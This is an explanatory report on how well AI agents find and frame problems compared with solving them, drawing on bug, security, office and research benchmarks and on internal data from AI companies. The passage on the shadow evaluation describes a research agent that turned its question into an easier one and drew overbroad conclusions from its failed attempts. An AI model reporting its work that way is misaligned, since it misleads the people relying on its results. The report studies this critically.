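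Kwa and colleagues had human times for their tasks, so they could predict the agents' success rate on each task from its length. They subtracted this prediction from the actual rate and compared the difference with the task's messiness score, the number of features of real work it contains. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. Each extra feature lowered success by about eight percentage points. For an agent working at its 50% horizon, that is roughly the effect of making the task one and a half times as long.

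This is a correlation across different tasks, so something other than messiness may be responsible. The factors unrelated to framing could also account for much of the effect. The human times may be too short for messy tasks because they leave out failed attempts, which would make the agents seem to do unusually badly on those tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether agents were improving more slowly on messy work. They divided the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. Agents succeeded less often on the messier half, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on both. However, even the messier half is fairly tidy compared with ordinary office work.

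In 2026, an analyst with access to METR's task data tried to identify which features make a task easier or harder for AI than expected for its length. The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each of the longer tasks, using the tools an agent would have, and grade it on about 25 features. These included whether an agent can check its exact score as it works, whether it can tell that it has passed, and whether it can choose the design of what it builds. The analyst then compared the grades with how far four recent models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, had performed above or below their fitted curves.

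The analysis found almost no clear effects. Before seeing the full results, the analyst had named three features as the most promising. Two of them were whether a task needs no new ideas and lets the agent estimate its score with little effort, and whether the agent can keep improving its result by combining known methods. The effects of all three were small and very uncertain, and one was in the opposite direction from what was expected. In a wider set of features, the only one with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, and that effect barely reached significance on one of three statistical measures.

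This is weak evidence that easy checking and clear scoring don't matter. The analyst still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that METR's suite is too narrow to show why, since it consists of software tasks that a program can grade. The suite is also too narrow to show much about framing, because its tasks differ only a little in how much framing they leave to the agent.

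## When finding and fixing are scored separately, which do AI systems do worse?

In software and a few other fields, researchers can score an AI system separately on finding a fault and fixing it. On most tests that do this, AI systems are worse at finding faults. The main exception is repairing a bug that somebody has already reported, where agents now find the right part of the program almost every time.

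### Bugs that somebody has reported

A programmer who receives a bug report still has to work out which lines of code are responsible, a step software researchers call *fault localisation*. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) cites research in which fault localisation took more than half of people's debugging time.

Many evaluations of automatic repair used to tell the system where the fault was. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025), success dropped significantly when a separate tool had to locate the fault. In a fixed pipeline of this kind, one program picks out suspicious code and a language model rewrites it, so a wrong pick usually ruins the repair. An agent, by contrast, can read other files, run the tests and choose a different place to edit.

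Shi and colleagues tested how much knowing the correct location helps an agent fix a bug. They gave bug reports from three benchmarks to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. In some runs they added the location that the accepted repair had changed, a description of the bug's cause, or both. They also had a model rewrite one set of reports to remove direct clues to the location. The table shows the percentage of bugs the agent repaired in one attempt.

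| Bugs | Report only | With the place | With the cause | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| The same, location clues removed | 68.4 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (reports with images) | 33.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 42.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (larger repairs) | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |

Telling agents exactly where to make the repair raised their scores by less than five points in every row, because they could already find the place themselves. In 89 to 99% of tasks, across three models and two benchmarks, agents without any guidance opened a file that the accepted repair had changed. Removing the location clues lowered scores by only five points, so a description of the symptoms was usually enough.

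Telling the agent a bug's cause often helped more than telling it the location. Given both, the agent fixed about a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified bugs it would otherwise have failed to fix, and about 40% when the bug reports had no location clues. Some of that gain may be leakage, since a model wrote the descriptions of the causes after seeing the correct fix, though it was told to leave the fix out. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an average fix changes nearly four files, the agent solved only six more of 221 tasks with the extra information. Shi and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so a difference that small could be chance. Most of the remaining failures on SWE-Bench Pro are failures to solve the problem.

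Specialised fault-localisation tools didn't help either. Shi and colleagues tried six of them with three models each, and repair success fell slightly in 17 of the 18 combinations. The tools got agents to the relevant code sooner, but when a tool pointed to the wrong file, agents tended to look there first, and some never recovered.

### Bugs that nobody has reported

All of those bugs came with a report or a failing test, so somebody had already noticed a problem. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such help. They collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents received the code from that date and had to report whatever bugs they could find.

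The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna, at the same reasoning setting that Shi and colleagues used, found 7.6%, compared with the 73.4% of reported bugs it repaired on SWE-bench Verified. The bugs and the scoring differ, so the two figures allow only a rough comparison. Nobody gave human programmers the same audit, and the maintainers had a year and a half and could learn of bugs from users.

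Even these scores required the researchers to divide up the work. When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to audit a whole project, it reported three or four bugs on average and stopped, and it found under 1% of the bugs the maintainers fixed. They got about ten times as many by splitting the projects into 740 small groups of files and starting a fresh session for each group. More effort also helped, mostly because agents reported more. Their precision, the share of their reports that matched a bug the maintainers fixed, never exceeded 8.1% with this method.

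Most of the unmatched reports were still correct. A panel of AI judges, which Paina and colleagues checked against a human grader, confirmed about 85% of the agents' findings as real bugs. The agents and the maintainers found different bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it should accept (18% against 7.7%), like the garden-tool shop's postcode form. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the real bugs that agents report would still be there in ten years.

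Agents may be able to tell which bugs matter most, but get worse at it as they go further down the list. In the short audits, GPT-5.6 Luna reported only 65 bugs across all 20 projects, and 32% of them matched the maintainers' fixes. Paina and colleagues calculate that even an ideal bug finder would score only 26 to 47%, because maintainers will go on fixing old bugs after the 18 months. Luna's shortest list was therefore about as well chosen as the measure can show. However, 65 reports is a small sample, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 17% on 86 reports.

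Part of the mismatch also comes from how the agents worked. They mainly read code, but about 15% of the maintainers' bugs showed up only in a particular computing environment or when someone looked at the output, compared with about 5% of the agents' findings.

### Security flaws

Security researchers divide the work into detecting a flaw, demonstrating that an attacker could use it, and patching it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests all three on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards. OpenAI's o3, running in the company's Codex software, patched 90% of the flaws when it had a description of each, demonstrated 47.5% when it had the full report, and detected 12.5% when it had only the system to search. It had up to three attempts at each task. The best agent at demonstration scored 67.5%, and no agent beat o3 at detection.

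These scores slightly overstate how hard finding is, because an agent got credit for detecting a flaw only if it also demonstrated it. The 12.5% therefore covers both steps. If o3 could demonstrate the flaws it found about as often as the ones in the reports, it found roughly a quarter of all the flaws.

AI systems now score close to 100% on some tests of patching flaws that have been described to them. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in an older benchmark that supplies a report of each flaw and an input that triggers it. The paper cautions that the model may have remembered published patches, and that a patch can block the triggering input without removing the flaw.

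OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) announced a benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores as 45.6% for detection, 72% for exploitation and 41.5% for repair. The repair score, the lowest of the three, also depends on detection, because the agent had to find each flaw before fixing it. The Decoder also reports that hints about the flaw's location raised the repair rate from 39% to 94% and the exploit rate from 63% to 96%. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the benchmark team's conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

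The detection score is also flawed. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the data and found at least four vulnerabilities that were labelled serious but that nobody could exploit in practice. An agent that correctly ignored them would have lost marks, though four out of about 120 is too few to change the result.

Progress in finding flaws is harder to measure than progress in exploiting them. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. But there was no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still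 had room to improve.

Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. It was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, which could have raised the count by increasing the amount of searching, even if the models were no better at it. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. It thought the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

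Agents did much better at finding flaws in a newer benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in real software for *CWE-bench* and asked agents to find and repair them within an hour. Agents received a description of the threats the system faced, but not the type, location or number of flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of single attempts, and at least once in four attempts on 79% of tasks. Because an agent can't repair a flaw it hasn't found, it must have found the planted flaws in at least 67% of single attempts.

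DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took both this test and the audit by Paina and colleagues. It found and repaired the planted flaws in 58% of attempts, but found only 15% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Planted flaws may stand out more than natural ones, and a security flaw has a definite consequence that an agent can test for. The results also fit the idea that agents are good at finding clear errors but much worse at predicting which of many imperfections someone will care about.

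### Problems in documents and messages

Outside software, the closest equivalent is a test of unprompted help. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 test cases about imaginary office workers, each with about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. Its benchmark is also called PROBE but is unrelated to the one for software bugs. Each case contains evidence of one obstacle, such as missing documentation. The agent has to pick out the relevant documents, identify the obstacle, and choose one of about 25 actions to remove it. It also has to fill in the action's details, such as who should get a reminder and what to request in it.

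All three scores run from 0 to 1. The first combines how many of the relevant documents the agent found with how many of its choices were relevant. The other two give half marks for answers that are mostly right.

| Model | Finding the documents | Identifying the obstacle | Resolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
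| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The three strongest models lost most of their marks before choosing an action. The most common mistake in identifying the obstacle was getting its root cause wrong, which happened in 65 to 85% of the failures that Pasternak and colleagues analysed. Once a model had identified the obstacle, it seldom chose the wrong kind of action, though it often left out details. GPT-4.1-mini was an exception, because it identified obstacles as well as the strongest models did but resolved only half as many.

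Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science averaged 0.71 for identification, with scores ranging from 0.46 to 0.86, and 0.67 for resolution. Their scores can't be compared with the models' because they worked from summaries about a hundredth as long as what the models read, without the irrelevant documents. For people too, resolving the obstacle was about as hard as identifying it when they didn't have to search for the relevant information.

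*TIDE* (2026) extended the test to offices with four to six problems at once. In a single pass, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 43% for identifying the problems and 36% for resolving them. Running several copies side by side didn't help, because they mostly found the same obvious problems. When the model instead searched in rounds, with a list of what it had already found and templates describing typical problems, its scores rose to 70% for identifying and 54% for resolving.

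The same method also raised scores on unreported software bugs, but identification rose only from 13% to 22%. In tests with GPT-5 mini, searching in rounds produced nearly all of the improvement in the offices. In software, rounds alone did not improve identification, and the entire gain came from the templates. A template supplies part of the framing by describing what a certain type of problem looks like and which evidence to connect.

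There is always something to find in both office tests, but a real assistant must also recognise when to do nothing. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, includes examples of both failing to act and acting needlessly. In one case the agent failed to start a user's usual morning weather routine, and in another it opened a shopping app and began an order although nothing called for one.

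### Why is finding harder?

Dividing an agent's success rate without help by its success rate when someone points out the fault gives an estimate of how often it finds faults on its own. This assumes that the faults it finds are about as easy to fix as the ones it misses.

| Task | Without help (%) | With help (%) | Implied chance of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing reported bugs (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 73.4 | 76.2 | 96% |
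| The same, location clues removed | 68.4 | 73.0 | 94% |
| Exploiting smart-contract flaws | 63 | 96 | 66% |
| Repairing smart-contract flaws | 39 | 94 | 41% |
| Demonstrating BountyBench flaws (o3) | 12.5 | 47.5 | 26% |

The models differ in age, and the help they get ranges from a function's name to a full report, so only the large differences mean much. The largest is between tasks that include a description of a symptom and tasks that don't.

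The size of the search space alone can't explain this. Agents navigate large programs very well when given a symptom to follow, and in the office test the models had only about 80 documents to read. Size matters more when there is no symptom, because the agent can't rule anything out, which is probably why dividing the software projects into small pieces helped so much.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the studies of baggage scans and mammograms found, but none of these benchmarks tests whether AI systems do too. Bugs were common in the audit by Paina and colleagues, with more than one known bug for every two files, yet agents missed most of them. They might do worse in a system that has one fault a year.

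False alarms affect how useful a search is more than whether it succeeds. At a precision of 8.1%, a maintainer would have to read about 12 reports for each bug that the project went on to fix. Most of the other 11 would describe real bugs, so the maintainer would mainly have to decide which ones to leave alone. In ordinary software, AI systems are therefore more likely to be weak at judging which bugs matter, though the well-chosen short lists suggest that they have some ability to do so.

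Agents also seem to have trouble knowing when they have finished. An agent repairing a reported bug can run the failing test, and one exploiting a smart contract can check whether the money has moved, but an agent auditing code has no similar way to check whether it has found every bug. This would explain why agents stopped after finding three or four bugs in a whole project, and perhaps why the same hints helped repairs more than exploits. If so, better software around the model could close part of the gap, as searching in rounds did for the office tasks.

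In all of these tests, however, researchers tell the agent what kind of thing to look for: bugs, security flaws under a stated threat, or an obstacle that one of 25 listed actions will remove. The agent never has to make that choice itself, as someone choosing a research question does. An agent auditing the garden-tool shop's code might well find the faulty postcode rule along with dozens of other real bugs, but it would report the same list whether or not orders had fallen.

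## Can AI agents choose and frame research questions?

Choosing a research question is more open-ended than auditing code for bugs, where the type of problem is already known. The researcher has to guess that there is something to find, that other people will care about it, and that the available methods can find it. No test program can check these guesses, and the researcher may not learn for months whether they were right.

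### Ideas before and after the work

AI systems have been able to produce novel-sounding research ideas for some time. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 language technology researchers each write a proposal, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate others. Another large group of researchers scored the proposals without knowing which came from the model. The AI ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.8.

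The comparison was a little unfair to the people, because most of them thought up their idea just for the study and considered it about average for them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 rough ideas that the model generated on each topic were distinct. The people and the model both worked on topics that Si and colleagues had chosen, such as reducing factual errors.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers again didn't know whether an idea came from a person or an AI. After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every criterion, including novelty, and the AI's lead disappeared. Someone reading a proposal can see that it differs from earlier work, but not whether it will succeed or whether a simpler method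 would do just as well. Choosing a research question depends on judging those things in advance, which the proposal ratings didn't capture.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whole projects with much newer models. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that people had written but not yet published, then asked original authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

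Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. A paper by an AI system from the company Sakana had already scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, but reviewers' decisions depend partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and report only the ones that are accepted.

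One of the two questions came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked whether a language model's persona, the stable patterns in how it behaves, can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The other question came from a group at the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data after reading some examples with the right answers attached. If a bank used such a model to predict which customers will repay a loan, the predictions could get worse without warning when the economy changed. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy drops but not when the data changes in harmless ways. The agent could inspect the inside of the model, but the alarm had to work without the right answers for the new cases.

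These are fairly detailed presented problems. The persona agent had to deliver a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on some behaviour it hadn't trained the model for. The alarm agent was told why existing detectors fail and given four features of these models that a good detector should exploit. People had therefore noticed and chosen the problems and done much of the framing. The agents still had to pick hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognise when to start again.

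Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics processors for experiments, and full web access. Their goal was to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference. They could get criticism from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent, a separate session of the model that saw only the finished PDF and a review form. Agents in trial runs had settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues told these two to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

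### What the experts thought

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and said they resembled the reviewers' own early approaches to the problem. They were also impressed by the literature reviews, and thought each paper contained a minor but relevant finding. For example, researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The persona agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

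The agents handled the engineering better than most collaborators had expected. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, including a missing folder that kept crashing four rented machines, though the researchers had to repair one bug in OpenClaw.

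The reviewers disliked the choice of data and experiments, and the conclusions drawn from them. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. The writing was also hard to follow, even after the researchers asked for a clearer version.

### Where the projects went wrong

The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried one, got some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. An early test then failed to show that the traits carried over to behaviour the agent hadn't trained for, so it dropped its planned main claim. Later, a fair comparison with a rival method overturned the claim that replaced it.

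The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small experiments. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never looked for a seventh. Instead, it changed the question and wrote a paper arguing, based on its own failed attempts, that nothing inside the model could help an alarm.

Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this step "a huge leap". Six failures can't prove that such alarms are impossible. The paper's other main claim was that no alarm can detect a change in the right answers if the data look the same as before. That is true, but it follows almost directly from the assignment, because the alarm has access only to the data, not the answers. The agent also produced an alarm that did not use the inside of the model and beat two published methods on artificial changes. On real changes, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on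 a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

So the alarm agent did reframe its problem, but into one that was easier to finish and less worth solving.

Its own reviewer had pointed out the error. The experts' main criticisms and the subagents' final reviews overlapped a great deal:

| Paper | The expert's criticism | The subagent's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
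| Personas | One measure may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Personas | The text is dense and full of hedges | A 40-line passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Alarm | The conclusion goes far beyond the experiments | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
| Alarm | There is no original positive result | The paper largely confirms what people already believed |

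The subagents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was honest but had little left to report. Africa noticed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The reviews listed the fatal objections among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

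The agents had good ideas at the start, and their subagents helped them learn what was wrong with their work, so it is too simple to say that AI systems can solve problems but can't find them. The agents failed to see which criticism meant they had to abandon the whole plan, and then to come up with a better one. That is also problem finding, but it happens in the middle of the work. The art students' drawings were most original when the students changed the arrangement after starting to draw, and the agents rarely made a change of that kind. They routinely used subagents for other jobs, but they seldom started over by giving a fresh subagent the original question without telling it about the failed attempts.

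Kirgis and colleagues describe the failure as a lack of creativity and judgement. Some of their co-authors would call it poor reasoning, or getting locked into an early belief. We can't tell from the logs which explanation is right. The logs also don't show that the AI reviewers have good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

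### Would more time or a better set-up have helped?

The agents had six days, while the original authors worked for months and used far more computing time. Even so, the persona agent spent about a third of its $3,000, and the alarm agent about 40%. One of them declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers then gave both agents an extra day, which is included in the six. The persona agent used it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

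When Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's Codex software, it had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of that time trying out hypotheses, and began to test one on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. Unlike the Opus agent, which had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, it found real data that had changed over time, but it too ended with a negative result and no new contribution. A rule about how many hours to explore probably wouldn't fix either problem, because the Opus agents explored too little before committing themselves and GPT-5.6 Sol explored for too long.

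More reasoning did help. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were so poor that the researchers didn't ask the experts to read them. Rewriting the agent's software helped less. The researchers asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the set-up using the logs of the trial runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, which is much the same mistake the research agents made.

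The instructions may have caused part of the failure, because the agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. A human researcher with six failed ideas and a compulsory deadline might also write up the failures.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. More seriously, no other human researchers got the same questions and the same six days. Many of them would have failed too, since NeurIPS rejects most papers people submit. We can conclude that these agents fell well short of the conference's standard, but we don't know how far they fell short of a capable researcher in the same position.

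### METR's tests of judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers newer models and includes two tasks whose answers no program can check. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes both. In one, the evaluation-design task, a model has to choose an ability worth measuring, invent a task that requires it, and specify what would count as success.

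Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true, because a design could be sound enough to meet a minimum standard and still measure something METR has no need to know. Newsroom America doesn't explain where METR set the bar or what it meant by useful, so it is unclear how close the best designs came to being useful.

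The change from one label to the other shows progress within a year. We can't use it to measure how fast the progress is, because nobody knows how far apart the two labels are, and a doubling time requires a quantity that can double. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments without having to write any, and they did worse than people. The research agents had a similar weakness when they gave a fatal objection and a minor one the same weight. But people disagree about philosophy too. If METR's human scorers agreed only as weakly as the expert judges of the art students' drawings did, part of the models' shortfall would be hard to interpret.

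Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, had shown a related weakness in June. When METR (2026) tested it before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, it solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In a normal METR task, the designers have already chosen the measure of success, so this weakness would not lower a model's score.

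The remark is one sentence about one task, and METR gives no score for it. It still influenced METR's overall assessment. METR couldn't find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do on its software tasks, but judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### Mathematics, where the questions are already famous

Posing a problem and solving it are easier to tell apart in mathematics than in almost any other subject. A conjecture is an exact statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved, so it is clear what would count as solving it. AI systems have now proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But people posed those conjectures, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that they were important. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve problems, but they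 provide almost no evidence about whether it can choose which ones to work on.

A long proof does involve some problem finding, because the solver has to guess which intermediate statements would be worth proving. But the solver can eventually tell that a guess was poor, because it doesn't lead to the theorem. The agent working on the TabPFN alarm had no such signal, since it could finish a weak paper just as neatly as a strong one.

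Mathematicians value a hard problem partly because trying to solve it tends to produce new ideas, which lead to the next questions. A proof that nobody learns from would solve the problem without producing those ideas or questions.

Long before language models, computer programs also produced questions that mathematicians took up. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti, which made conjectures about graphs, meaning networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points, counted in steps along the lines, is never greater than the number of points in the largest group in which no two are directly joined. For four points joined in a row, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the largest such group has two points, so the conjecture holds. Fan Chung proved it for all connected graphs in 1988.

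Graffiti could easily generate statements that looked true, but it was hard to keep it from producing thousands of dull ones. Fajtlowicz later had the program keep a new conjecture only if no stored graph contradicted it and if, for at least one of those graphs, it gave a sharper limit than every conjecture the program already had. This is a crude test of whether a statement is interesting, but a program can apply it in seconds. Nobody has an equally quick test for whether a question about model personas is worth spending six days on.

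In later work, people and machines shared the problem finding. For *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a list of geometric measurements. The network did much better than chance, which meant that the signature and the measurements were connected, and an analysis showed that its predictions depended mostly on three of the measurements. Mathematicians used this to write a conjecture, found that it was false in some cases, and proved a corrected version. The network had detected a pattern they hadn't known about, but people had suspected that the algebraic and geometric sides of knot theory might be related, chosen what to measure, and turned the pattern into a statement worth proving. Unlike the research agents, they also revised the conjecture when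 it turned out to be wrong instead of giving up on the connection.

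## What does real work handed to AI agents show?

AI companies can check how agents do on real work because their staff now give agents large numbers of tasks every day. Nobody has adjusted those tasks to make them fair, self-contained or easy to grade.

Agents do much worse on this work than their benchmark results suggest. The work consists of *delegated tasks*, which a person has already chosen and handed over. That person noticed that the task needed doing, put it ahead of other work and usually did some of the framing. Benchmarks leave out problem finding, but it can contribute to the gap only through whatever framing the person left unfinished.

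### How OpenAI scores its staff's tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses tasks from sessions in which people in the company's research organisation, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects, worked with coding agents. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody times a person on the same tasks, so OpenAI sorts them by an estimate of how long a human would need.

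Leaving out sessions with no clear outcome probably makes the agents look better. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a crashing program, the session usually ends with a program that runs or one that doesn't. But if the researcher asks whether an idea deserves a bigger experiment, the classifier may find no clear outcome. The scored tasks are therefore skewed towards those with verifiable results, as METR's are, though probably less strongly.

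The September figures include successes where a human helped the agent. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated the method for its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), whose main figures include only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Many people would also fail by that rule, since a new employee who needed one correction halfway through a task would count as a failure.

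### What the agents finished

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's success rates for two bands of task length. The horizons in the table are rough estimates, made by fitting METR's success curve to the two rates in each column and treating every task as if its length were the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

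| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, not far from the four months on METR's chart. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved, because the October curve is flatter. The 80% result is fragile, since it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

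OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. Researchers could have learned which jobs agents are good at.

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for users. If monitoring tasks tend to be shorter, that could explain some of the difference.

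Agents did far better at watching training runs, which is a kind of noticing, than at writing code. These two rates don't fit a simple rule that AI systems are worse at noticing problems than at solving them. But somebody had told the agents which run to watch, and if most runs are healthy, an agent that always reports no problem will be right most of the time. To judge how well agents notice faults, we would need to know what share of the real faults they caught.

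Agents seem to be good at tracing a fault once a person has seen a symptom. OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This agrees with the tests in which agents given a bug report nearly always found the right part of the program.

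### Who still chooses the work

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI said that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a similar statement from November, that humans are "still central to AI development".

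OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the tokens, or pieces of text, that the agents produced. This is weak evidence of how many decisions agents make, because a decision can be very short. At the garden-tool shop, "fix the missing orders first" is five words, while the repair might take several pages of code. It is even weaker evidence of what agents *could* do, because researchers may prefer to make these decisions themselves.

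Interviews with OpenAI's researchers bear more directly on the quality of agents' ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are recollections from people who worked closely with the agents, and "helped to generate" could describe anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that suggested it. Still, they are some of the only evidence from real projects about where ideas came from, and they suggest that the division of labour changed between the two models.

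A month before OpenAI's second report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the company's new model and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. It also found that agents were automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

That finding doesn't show how much the agents depended on people, since being involved could mean correcting one word or redesigning a whole component. Even when nobody steps in, the agents may not be finding their own problems, because a person can ask for a change and then leave the agent to work alone.

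### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

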